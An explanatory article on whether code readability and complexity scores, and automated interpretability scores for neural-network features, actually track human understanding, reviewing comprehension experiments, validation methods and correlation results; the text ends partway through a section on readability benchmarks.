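# Do readability and interpretability scores track what people understand?

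## What readability and interpretability scores claim to measure

A readability score is a number that software calculates to estimate how easily a person can read a piece of source code. An interpretability score estimates how well a person could make sense of one internal part of a neural network. Programmers have had formulas for rating code since the 1970s and use them to find code that needs rewriting. Researchers who study neural networks use interpretability scores to compare methods for breaking a network into parts. Software usually calculates both kinds of score without testing readers, so the scores can be wrong about what people understand.

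In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) give the example of a short, well-known program that works out the day of the week for a date. The program needs an offset for each month, because months begin on different weekdays. It stores these offsets encoded as text and recovers them by arithmetic on the characters' numeric codes. All five developers who rated the program gave it the lowest mark, 1 out of 5. Yet four established readability models placed its readability between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of 1,100 code samples.

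Wang and Barr use the example to introduce their own model, which ranked the program low, as did a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The example shows how far a score can differ from readers' judgments, but one hand-picked program cannot show how often the older models are wrong.

### Judgement, ability and text

Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer, who built an early readability model, defined readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand" (quoted in De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026, *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*). Researchers usually collect this judgment as a rating, often from 1 to 5.

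Comprehensibility is how easily a given kind of reader can build a correct understanding of a piece of code, so it depends on the reader as well as the code. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, treat it as a comparison between snippets. One snippet can be harder to understand than another, but comprehensibility has no natural unit of measurement.

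Complexity is a property of the text. Anyone can count branches, levels of nesting or lines without asking a single programmer.

The three often go together, which is why people use the words interchangeably, but they don't have to. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, point out that tidy code may still confuse a reader who does not know the libraries it calls or is misled by a name. But a programmer who recognises the pattern may understand a heavily branched function at once.

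People also misjudge their own understanding. De Silva and colleagues reanalysed a study in which students and professional developers read Java methods, said whether they understood them and, if they said yes, answered three questions about the code. Readers claimed to understand the method in 304 of 440 cases. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those cases, and at most one correctly in 89. A score could therefore predict readers' claims perfectly and still predict their answers poorly. The marks for the day-of-week program are also judgements, and a developer who gives it 1 out of 5 might still work out exactly what it returns, given enough time.

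### What goes into a code score and what comes out

The simplest scores are computed directly from properties of the code. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches gets the minimum score of 1, even if its arithmetic is hard to follow, and a function with one condition and one loop scores 3.

Other scores are learned from ratings. Their makers collect human marks for some snippets, measure properties of the same snippets, and fit a formula that turns the measurements into a predicted mark. Wang and Barr reproduce a compact one, published by Daryl Posnett and colleagues in 2011:

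z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

Here L is the number of lines, H is the entropy of the text (roughly, how varied its characters are), and V is Halstead volume, the number of symbols in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) then converts z into a probability that the code is readable.

A program with 30 symbols, 16 of them distinct, on three lines has a volume of 30 × 4 = 120. With an entropy of 4.5, the formula gives z = −0.64, or a probability of about 0.35. A program of 120 symbols, 32 of them distinct, on fifteen lines has a volume of 600. At the same entropy, its z is about −11.7 and its probability is practically zero. Brevity therefore raises the score a great deal, while no term in the formula depends on what the symbols mean. A formula like this can penalise a lookup table disguised as a string only through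 the disguise's effect on length and character variety.

A language model can also give the score directly. Wang and Barr prompted a model to act as a software engineer and rate a piece of code from 0 to 20, considering six criteria that included nesting, clarity of intent and whether each line performs one action. The model returns a number and a short explanation. For their main comparisons, they ran the prompt three times per sample and averaged the scores. Because the model receives the whole text, including names and comments, its score can depend on meaning. How it reaches that score is much harder to inspect than Posnett's three terms.

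### Neurons, features and their scores

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. No programmer wrote its reasoning down in source code. The numbers are called activations, and each unit that produces one is called a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the ideal case of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise. When a researcher turns this neuron up or down, the output shifts towards or away from blue things.

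Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "blue" produces the activations (2, 2) while "loud" produces (2, −2). The first neuron's activation is 2 for both words, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. The sum of the two activations is 4 for "blue" and 0 for "loud", and the first minus the second is 0 for "blue" and 4 for "loud". The sum and the difference correspond to directions in the space of activations. Researchers call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning.

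Real networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so nobody can find the directions by inspection. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to find them. It learns to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and to rebuild the original list from those few. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained an SAE that represents each list of 256 numbers with at most 8 of 8,192 possible features.

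An SAE's features have no labels. To learn whether a feature means anything to a person, somebody has to look at the inputs that activate it. Because there are thousands of features, researchers now mostly use software for this work, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes. The result is an automated interpretability score. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version on single neurons. A language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description, such as "verbs of planning" or "loud sounds". It then sees 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that do not, and sorts them using only the description. The score is the share it sorts correctly.

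No person takes part in this procedure. Korznikov and colleagues rely on earlier work that found that such scores agree closely with human assessments, so how well their score reflects human judgment depends on how well that finding holds up. The sorting test also covers only part of what researchers usually mean by a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity both predict a concept and causally affect what the network does with it, but a description can sort passages perfectly even if the unit it describes has almost no effect on the network's behavior. A low score is also ambiguous, because a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

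### How to check a measure of something nobody can see

Researchers can observe only the effects of comprehension, so they cannot check a measure of understanding against understanding itself. They rely instead on what Arvan and colleagues call a comprehension proxy, a task paired with a measure, such as predicting a program's output and the time that takes. The task and the measure have to be interpreted together, because accuracy on trivial questions is weak evidence of understanding.

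Validating a score means gathering evidence that it tracks what it is named after. The most common way is to compare it with a ground truth, which is a result obtained without using the score. For code, this might be the answers of fifty readers or a ranking agreed by experienced engineers. For a network, it might be a mechanism that researchers already know because they built it in. The term "ground truth" is too strong for code, because these answers and rankings are themselves proxies.

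The comparison usually produces a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. If readers order four snippets A, B, C, D from easiest to hardest and a score orders them A, B, D, C, then Spearman's rho, which is based on the differences in rank, is 0.8. Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs, is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, because five of the six pairs agree and one does not. Wang and Barr's own model averages about 0.63 on Spearman's measure across six sets of ratings. With a correlation of that size, a model can still rank individual snippets far from where readers would rank them.

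Any result also needs a baseline. One baseline is chance level, the score a participant or program would get without understanding the thing tested. In the sorting task it is 0.5, since half of the passages are active and guessing would get 10 of the 20 right on average. Korznikov and colleagues gave one ordinary network's neurons an average score of 0.565, which is barely above chance. A stricter baseline is a null model, a comparison case known to lack the property being tested for, such as a network with random weights. If its features score as well as those of a trained network, the score cannot be detecting what the network learned in training.

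Researchers can also change the thing scored and see whether the score moves as it should. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on automatic measures of the quality of language-model output, requires a measure to fall when someone makes the material worse and to hold still when the quality stays the same. For code, researchers can use a behaviour-preserving transformation, a change that leaves every output as it was. For example, renaming the variable `total` to `q7` throughout a program doesn't affect what the program does, but makes it harder to read. The response rate is the share of deliberately worsened versions that a score rates below their originals, so a score that falls for 90 versions out of 100 has a response rate of 90%. Wang and Barr ran a test of this kind with thirteen types of rewrite.

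Networks allow similar changes, such as a change of basis, which rewrites internal activity in different coordinates. In the two-neuron example, a researcher could replace the activations with their sum and difference and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. If every step between the activations and those weights is linear, the network's outputs stay the same. But the layer now has one neuron for "blue" and another for "loud", so a score that rates neurons one at a time would rise sharply.

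### Why the question matters now

Programmers increasingly read code written by AI. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used AI coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and estimated that adopting such agents raised the lines of code added by 30%, but they found no increase in completed work that they could distinguish from zero. They attribute the shortfall to code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

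Reviewers are also uneasy about this code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so had an interest in the result, but Chen and Stratton's records of actual reviews support the same conclusion. Reviewers could use a trustworthy readability score to decide where to slow down, and an agent could use one as a target before a person sees its code. A score that rates the day-of-week program highly would mislead both.

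Korznikov and colleagues use interpretability scores as quantitative evidence that their network's neurons are more interpretable than those of an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Their network averages 0.866, and the ordinary one averages 0.605. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that inflated scores could mislead readers of papers that use them to rank methods, and anyone who bases a safety claim on them.

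Nir Shavit, a professor at MIT, doubts that readable code has much of a future. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (October 2026), he argues that AI systems write tidy code only because they learned from human examples. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then trained against themselves and came to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to become similarly hard to explain once models train to optimise instead of imitate. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people can test but mostly cannot understand. Trusted AI tools would verify that a program is correct and safe, and the AI that wrote it could always modify it, so nobody would need to write comments or choose clear names.

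This forecast relies on an analogy with chess programs, which have an unambiguous result to optimise, whereas much of what people want from software is never written down as a test. Wang and Barr expect legal and regulatory rules to require human auditing of deployed software for the foreseeable future. They add that readable code also helps the agents, because it uses less of the limited text a model can work on at once. Even if Shavit is right, only half of the problem goes away. Shavit allows that people could still look inside such programs at great expense, as physicists probe nature, but doubts they would learn much. Researchers who study neural networks are already in that position, and they would still need to know whether a high score means that anyone has understood what they found.

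## Choosing human tasks that show whether code is understood

To check a readability score, researchers need results from people who have read the code. They must choose the readers, the snippets, the task and what to measure, and there is no standard combination. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, catalogued 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found that almost every one had its own way of measuring understanding. Most of the experimenters never defined comprehension, so in practice it meant whatever their task required. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) warns that anyone combining such results cannot know which experimenters meant to measure the same thing.

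### What the readers do

In 77 of the 95 experiments, readers had to provide information about the code. Arvan and colleagues extended the catalogue to March 2026 and counted 37 studies with comprehension questions, 30 with output prediction and 25 with summaries. Thirteen studies used comprehensibility ratings and 9 used bug finding.

To predict output, a reader works out by hand the result of running a piece of code on a given input. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviews 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code. In one of its examples, `y` is −10 and the reader must give the value of `x` after `x = ++y`. The answer is −9, because `++` adds one to `y` before the program copies it to `x`. Scoring the answer takes no judgment, and the answer is hard to get right without following the code. But a reader can follow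 code without knowing what it is for. Someone could trace the day-of-week program correctly, one character code at a time, and never notice that it returns weekdays.

Comprehension questions vary widely in what they test. Arvan and colleagues sorted 111 questions from earlier experiments and found that 34 required readers to simulate the program, 27 were about what the code or its parts were for, and 30 were about syntax. Readers can answer some syntax questions, such as how many loops a program contains, without understanding the program.

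Summaries come closest to testing whether a reader knows the purpose of the code, but someone has to grade them. In a study by Arvan and colleagues, pairs of researchers from the team graded students' summaries from 1 to 5 and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A student could also write a passable summary of some methods from the name alone, such as `isValidProjectName` in that study.

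Finding or fixing a bug is closer to what programmers do at work. But Wyrich and colleagues point out that repairing and extending code also takes problem-solving skill, so a reader can understand a program and still fail. With an AI assistant, a programmer can also finish the task without understanding the program. *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (Qiao and Haque, 2025) measured performance and comprehension separately in 18 graduate students who worked on existing code, and found a gap between the two.

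Seven studies tested memory instead. Oliveira and colleagues describe one in which readers had three minutes to memorise a program and four minutes to write it out again. Wyrich and colleagues consider this task unsuitable unless researchers design it very carefully. People can recite text they don't understand, and a reader who has forgotten a program's exact lines may still know what it does.

Ratings are quick to collect, and they fit Buse and Weimer's definition of readability as a human judgement. This makes them the right ground truth for a score meant only to predict opinions. But they are poor evidence of comprehension, because De Silva and colleagues' Java readers often said they understood a method and then answered questions about it incorrectly. Even so, 9 of the 54 studies in Oliveira and colleagues' review collected only opinions.

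### What the researchers measure

Correctness is the most common measure. Arvan and colleagues found 80 studies that used it, 50 that used time, 37 that used ratings and 30 that used physiological recordings of the reader's eyes, brain or body. Researchers can combine almost any measure with almost any task, but 37 of the 95 older experiments used only one kind of measure.

Measuring understanding by only time or only correctness is risky because the two can disagree about which code is easier. Suppose a function called `average` divides by the wrong number. Readers who trust the name predict its output in ten seconds and get it wrong. Another function adds up a long column of figures, and its readers take a minute but all get it right. The misleading function is easier judged by time but harder judged by correctness. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Profiles for Validity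 Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, searched for studies that had compared the two measures. Three studies found no correlation and two found a correlation, and nothing in their designs explained the difference.

Some researchers count only the time readers spend on correct answers. This excludes fast wrong answers, but it also excludes the readers who had the most trouble. If half the readers get a snippet wrong, the times of the other half may make it look easy.

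Correctness scores can miss differences in understanding when the questions are too easy. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines, sometimes with an AI chatbot, and then answer four multiple-choice questions without it. The students averaged 3.22 correct answers after using the chatbot and 3.23 after reading alone. They earned full marks on about half of the tasks, which left little room for scores to improve.

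White and colleagues also fitted each student with a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and timed how quickly the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. Responses were 11.2% slower in the chatbot condition, although the students' ratings of their workload did not change significantly. An experimenter using only the quiz and the ratings would have missed the difference. The slower responses don't show that the code had become harder, since the students were also using a chatbot while they read. But they were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when they no longer had the chatbot.

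More than a quarter of the papers from 2010 to 2019 in Wyrich and colleagues' catalogue used physiological recordings. Eye trackers record where readers look and for how long, and brain scanners and electrodes record changes in blood flow or electrical activity. These methods appeal to researchers because they follow the reading as it happens, while a quiz records only the outcome. But a long look at a line may reflect confusion or interest. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found two studies that compared physiological measures with time and correctness, and neither showed a correlation. One of them also compared its recordings with readers' ratings and found no correlation there either.

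Gaze also depends on the task. *A Tale of Two Comprehensions* (2024) tracked the eyes of 27 people and found that their attention differed somewhat between reading summaries of code and writing them. A recording of gaze therefore can't replace a task with right and wrong answers. Wyrich and colleagues regard most of this work as a test of feasibility, which seems fair given how thin the evidence is.

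### Who reads, and what they read

About 54% of the papers in the catalogue used only students as readers, and fewer than 10% used only professionals. The median number of participants was 34. The reliance on students matters because programming experience usually affects comprehension. Muñoz Barón and colleagues collected 49 pieces of evidence on whether it does, of which 37 pointed to an effect and 12 did not. Some of the 12 came from experiments whose participants had similar levels of experience, which would make an effect hard to find.

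Readers' backgrounds also affect how much they agree with one another. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked ten Java developers at JetBrains to rate 30 snippets. Their readability ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the team's earlier study, developers from a variety of companies agreed much less about the same snippets. Sergeyuk and colleagues think that a shared codebase gave the ten similar views, but they also used a different agreement statistic and avoided the missing ratings that had been a problem in the earlier study. If they are right about the codebase, a score fitted to one company's ratings may not suit another company.

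The median experiment in the catalogue used only nine snippets. Experimenters wrote their own snippets in 38 of the 95 studies and took code from open-source projects in 22, while three studies included private industrial code. Code written for an experiment is less realistic but easier to control. Researchers can, for instance, replace every name with a single letter to force people to work line by line.

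Length needs particular care because if the harder snippets in an experiment are also the longer ones, a program that only counts lines will seem to measure understanding. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put the “Code” Back in “Code Comprehension Study”*, found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier comprehension metrics and may have distorted past results. But length doesn't always make code harder. Of the 13 studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found, six showed an effect of length and seven did not. None of the studies that used only experts showed an effect.

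### Fourteen proxies against five engineers

Researchers can choose from many combinations of task and measure, and they need to know which ones to trust. Arvan and colleagues tested 14 of them against the agreed judgement of experienced engineers, because nobody had validated an existing proxy to use as the standard.

The researchers took eight methods from large open-source Java projects. Each method was 18 to 22 lines long and used only Java's standard types. They removed the comments but kept the original names. Five professional engineers then ranked the methods by how hard they were to understand. Four of the engineers had 10 to 20 years of experience, and the fifth had more.

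The engineers ranked the methods using the Delphi technique, a procedure for reaching a group judgement when there is no known right answer. In the first round, each engineer worked alone, described what every method did, ranked all eight and gave reasons for the ranking. In the second, they read anonymous summaries of their disagreements and could revise their rankings. In the third, they debated anonymously on a web forum. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.85 in the second and 0.93 in the third. The engineers disagreed about the order of 13 of the 28 pairs of methods at the start, but only 4 by the end. Arvan and colleagues averaged the five final rankings into one.

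Next, 44 computer science undergraduates worked through the same eight methods, each in a different random order. They read a method, predicted its output for one input, summarised it, answered a question about its syntax and rated its difficulty. For `isValidProjectName`, they had to say what it returns for the input "al_", and whether the variable that holds the maximum length appears in a condition. The researchers averaged the students' results for each method, ranked the methods by each proxy in turn, and compared every ranking with the engineers'. These are nine of the 14 results:

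| Students' result | Kendall's tau with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of how difficult the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how difficult the method was to understand | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to decide on the task rating | 0.18 |
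| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness on the syntax question | −0.37 |

Counting pairs makes these numbers easier to interpret. Eight methods make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. With no ties, if the two rankings agree on the order of 26 pairs and disagree on 2, tau is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. A tau of 0.64 means they agree on 23 pairs and disagree on 5, and a tau of 0.50 means they agree on 21 and disagree on 7.

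A random order of the eight methods would match the engineers' ranking this well about once in 1,150 tries, because only 35 of the 40,320 possible orders conflict with a given ranking on two pairs or fewer. Including equally strong reversals doubles the probability to 0.17%, in line with the p-value of 0.002 that Arvan and colleagues report. With only eight methods, tau has to reach about 0.64 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The probability is 3.1% for a tau of 0.64 and 6.1% for 0.57, the next lower possible value.

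Arvan and colleagues recommend the time to predict output as a reliable proxy that takes few resources to measure, and it is the best supported of the 14. Testing 14 proxies makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.36%. Of the results in the table, only the time to predict output meets that stricter threshold.

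The order of the other proxies is much less certain. The gap between the best proxy and the students' ratings of task difficulty is only three pairs out of 28. Arvan and colleagues describe the ratings' correlation with the experts' rankings as weak in one place and moderate in another. They report that the proxies kept roughly the same order when they combined the experts' rankings in other ways or analysed students individually. But those checks reuse the same eight methods, so they cannot show whether the order would hold for different code.

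Syntax questions were a poor test of understanding, whether measured by time or correctness. Students tended to answer them correctly more often for methods the engineers found harder (tau = −0.37), but with only eight methods this could easily be chance. Arvan and colleagues conclude that some earlier experiments should be re-examined. One tested richer visual displays of code by timing answers to yes-or-no questions about its structure, and the improvement it found may mean only that people spotted structural features faster.

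### Objections to the design

The ground truth is itself a set of opinions. Arvan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that no objective measure exists, that people compare things more consistently than they rate them one at a time, and that the overall pattern holds when they use any single engineer's ranking. These are reasonable grounds for using the ranking as a reference point, but they don't show that it is accurate. The rise in W from 0.74 to 0.93 means that the engineers came to agree more, and people can persuade each other of something false, although anonymity and the freedom to keep disagreeing reduced the pressure to conform. The engineers might also have judged difficulty by imagining how much tracing each method would take, which would have given output prediction an advantage.

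The methods were also short, and they were static, meaning they could run without an object that holds data from elsewhere in the program. Arvan and colleagues chose them to keep background knowledge and project context from interfering. They accept that the results may not extend to code that depends on custom types or frameworks, where much of the difficulty may lie outside the code shown. Each method also had only one output question, and the time it takes to answer depends on the input. An input that fails a method's first check takes seconds to trace, however complicated the rest of the method is.

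Another objection is that the study compares students with professionals, who read code differently. Arvan and colleagues reply that the mismatch is deliberate. They argue that most researchers will keep using students, who are cheap and available, but want to draw conclusions about professionals, so they need to know whether students' results approximate professionals' judgements. They add that giving both groups the same tasks would not have validated any proxy, because both could be slow on the same method for reasons unrelated to comprehension. This justifies the comparison for their purpose, but leaves open whether professionals' own times would match the engineers' ranking equally well.

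### Knowledge and practice

Prior knowledge can make code easier to understand. The method `atan2`, for example, calculates an angle from two coordinates, which is easier to recognise for someone who remembers trigonometry. Arvan and colleagues tested the students on the concepts behind the methods. Students whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had about 40% higher odds of writing a good summary. Knowledge had no clear effect on how long they took, which is another reason not to rely on correctness alone.

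Time has a different problem, because people speed up with practice. Students spent 15.6 seconds less in total on a method for each place later it came in the session, or almost two minutes less if it came eighth rather than first. Accuracy did not fall, so the students were probably getting used to the format rather than tiring and rushing. Each student had a different random order, which spread the gain across all eight methods. With one fixed order, the last method would have looked much easier than it was. Wyrich and colleagues found 69 experiments in which the same people worked under every condition, and in 24 of them the experimenters neither randomised nor balanced the order.

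### Designing a study

Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*, recommend that researchers start from the goal of the study and only then choose a task. They distinguish between analysing individual statements, forming an overall picture of a program and judging whether the code is correct or well made. Tracing a program mainly exercises analysis, summarising it requires the overall picture, and debugging it requires judgement. Taken together with the evidence above, their advice suggests a procedure for checking a readability score:

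1. Write down who the score is for and what those people should be able to do after reading the code. Recruit readers like them, or explain why students will do.
2. Choose a task that needs that ability. To test whether readers can follow behaviour, use output prediction with several inputs per snippet. To test whether they grasp the purpose, use summaries, disguise names that give the answer away, and have two people grade each one.
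3. Use more than eight snippets. With 30, a tau of about 0.26 is already significant at the 5% level. Few people can concentrate on 30 snippets in one sitting, so give each reader a share of them.
4. Keep the snippets similar in length, or check whether the score still predicts the results among snippets of the same length.
5. Try the questions on a few people first, and replace any that nearly everyone gets right or wrong.
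6. Start each session with a practice task, shuffle the snippets for every reader, and test what readers already know about the subject matter.
7. Record time and correctness separately, and decide in advance how to treat wrong answers. Add a rating if the score is supposed to predict opinions as well.
8. Before comparing the score with anything, split the readers into two groups at random and compare the groups' rankings of the snippets. If the two rankings differ widely, the results are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

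## Comparing code scores with human results

To check a score against human results, a researcher needs each snippet's score and a number that summarises how readers did with that snippet, such as their average time, share of correct answers or average rating. The researcher then calculates a rank correlation between the scores and the human results. Researchers should collect the human results before readers see any score, because seeing a score can bias their judgements towards it.

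A complexity score is higher for code that is supposed to be harder, so it should correlate positively with the time people take and negatively with their correctness. A readability score should show the opposite correlations.

When a score is learned from data, researchers also fit the formula to some snippets and test it on others. Otherwise, a formula with enough adjustable weights could match the ratings of any fifty snippets, including chance variation, and still predict ratings of new snippets poorly. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the snippets into ten parts, fit the formula to nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every snippet has a prediction. Testing on a whole dataset left out of the fitting is stricter, because snippets from one dataset share the same raters, instructions and style of code.

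### Two complexity scores on one function

This function counts how often a number in one list equals a number in another:

```java
int countMatches(int[] a, int[] b) {
    int matches = 0;
    for (int x : a) {
        for (int y : b) {
            if (x == y) {
                matches++;
            }
        }
    }
    return matches;
}
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 4: one for the function itself, plus one for each of its two loops and one for its condition.

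SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017, partly because cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) sets out its rules. A loop or condition adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting around it. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing. In `countMatches`, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the condition 3, totalling 6.

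*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, by Peitek, Apel and colleagues, gives the example of a function that sorts three numbers. It has three conditions in a row, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Its cyclomatic complexity is also 4, but its cognitive complexity is only 3. Replacing every name in either function with a random letter would not change either score.

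To build their readability model, Buse and Weimer asked 121 students to rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5, measured 25 properties of the code, such as line length and indentation, and trained a program to separate the more readable snippets from the less readable ones. Posnett's three-term formula, derived from the same ratings, predicted them more accurately with far fewer measurements.

### Complexity scores against comprehension tasks

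Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019). This is the study in which participants often claimed to understand code and then answered questions about it wrongly. The researchers chose 50 methods of about 30 to 70 lines from ten Java systems, selecting for as much variation on the metrics as possible. The 63 participants, mostly students, each received up to eight methods, for a total of 444 readings.

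Participants could open related code and search the web, as they would at work. The software hid each method before asking three questions about it: what a name meant, what a call to another part of the program did, and why the method used an external component. Of the metrics, 105 described the code, 11 described its documentation, and the other five covered the reader's programming experience and how widely other projects used the same libraries.

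None of the 121 code scores adequately measured understanding. Muñoz Barón and colleagues point out that only one correlated even weakly with the time readers took (0.11). Eight correlated weakly with readers' own judgements, the strongest at −0.13.

Another team reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 46 developers and 324 readings, and argued that metrics should work better together than alone. It used LASSO regression, which gives each metric a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful metrics to zero. The resulting formula separated code that developers understood from code they didn't to some degree, but the relationship was small, and the team wanted more data. Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combining metrics on the full set of readings, which improved their predictions but left them too inaccurate for practical use.

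The reanalysis makes a reasonable case that single metrics understate what can be learned from code. But with 121 metrics and only 50 methods, a formula has more weights than there are methods, so it can easily fit chance patterns.

De Silva and colleagues repeated this work with ten kinds of model, including two language models, and added Buse and Weimer's ratings. They compared every model with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer. The models often failed to beat these baselines, and the second can be hard to beat. In 363 of 440 readings, for example, the reader did not answer all three questions correctly, so a program that always predicts this outcome is right 82.5% of the time.

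Cognitive complexity was not among the 121 metrics. To test it, Muñoz Barón and colleagues searched for earlier experiments whose code and results they could obtain, and found ten, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They calculated the score for every snippet, correlated it with each experiment's results, and averaged the correlations by type of measure:

| Human measure | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range |
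|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rating of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

All the averages except the last have the expected sign. The result for time is large by the usual conventions, but the result for correctness is close to zero. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers spent longer on harder code and so still got the answer right. They conclude that cognitive complexity is the first purely code-based score validated for at least some aspects of understanding.

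That conclusion is fair for comprehension time, with two limits. First, almost all the snippets were simple. SonarSource's tool warns about functions that score above 15, and only two of the ten experiments included any, so the results cannot show whether 15 is a sensible threshold. Second, the analysis does not compare the score with a plain line count, so some of the 0.54 correlation may reflect length.

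### Single readings and averages

This meta-analysis includes data from Scalabrino and colleagues, but the best metric in their own study had a correlation of only 0.11 with time. The two studies used different metrics and also calculated correlations differently. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated metrics with individual readings, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the readings of each snippet, which removes much of the variation between fast and slow readers.

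The same score can correlate much more strongly with reading times when the times are averaged over more readers. Suppose differences between snippets account for 10% of the variation in reading times, and luck and differences between readers account for the rest. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true difficulty of the snippets, its expected correlation with single reading times is 0.5 × √0.10, or about 0.16. If nine people read each snippet and the researcher averages their times, the expected correlation is about 0.35. With 121 readers it is about 0.48.

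Peitek and colleagues asked 19 students to predict the output of 16 short Java programs while lying in a brain scanner, with at most 60 seconds for each program. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.22 between the number of lines and the time taken. But they also list the average time for each program, and tau between those averages and the line counts is about 0.43. The 0.22 was probably calculated from individual times rather than averages.

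The correlation for single readings indicates how well a score predicts the time a particular person will need, while the correlation for averages indicates how well it ranks code for a typical reader. A score that ignores the reader can be expected to do well only at ranking code for a typical reader. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which correlation each one reports.

### Reading code in a brain scanner

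Peitek and colleagues looked for decreases in brain activity as well as increases. Some regions are active when the mind wanders and become less active during demanding work, so a bigger drop there suggests a heavier mental load.

The study used four main scores to represent different ideas of complexity: number of lines, a Halstead measure of vocabulary, cyclomatic complexity, and DepDegree, which counts how values flow from one statement to another. Lines, vocabulary and DepDegree had correlations of −0.41 to −0.46 with correctness, so students tended to make more mistakes on code that scored higher. Cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of −0.09 with correctness and 0.06 with time, and it was unrelated to the drop in activity in brain regions linked to mind-wandering. For lines and vocabulary, correlations with that drop ranged from −0.30 to −0.42.

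Two of the programs have the same cyclomatic complexity, 7, but were not equally hard for students. The first checks wind speeds against hurricane categories, and the second checks whether one string contains another. All the students got the hurricane program right, in 21.5 seconds on average. Only 32% got the string program right, and they took 50.2 seconds. Cyclomatic complexity counts every path through a program, but a reader predicting one output needs to follow only one. In the hurricane program, a student could skip the remaining conditions after finding the one that applied.

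The researchers then tested 37 more scores. Counting branches or measuring how deeply loops are nested worked better than cyclomatic complexity. Cognitive complexity also worked slightly better than cyclomatic complexity. With so many scores, several brain regions and only 16 programs, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The programs' cyclomatic complexity ranged only from 3 to 8, so a relationship could still appear among much more complicated functions.

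The best predictor of correctness in the study was the students' own judgement of complexity. After leaving the scanner, they sorted the programs into piles by complexity, and these judgements had a correlation of −0.77 with correctness, much stronger than any of the four main scores. The students had already struggled with the code before they judged it. Peitek and colleagues warn that judgements based only on how code looks, which are common in readability studies, could misrepresent its complexity.

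### Readability scores against ratings

Most tests of readability scores use ratings of that kind. Wang and Barr combined the five public datasets they could find with a small one of their own, MBJP, for a total of 1,100 code samples. In every set, the human results to predict are ratings or votes rather than reading times or correct answers, so the benchmark tests how well scores match people's opinions.

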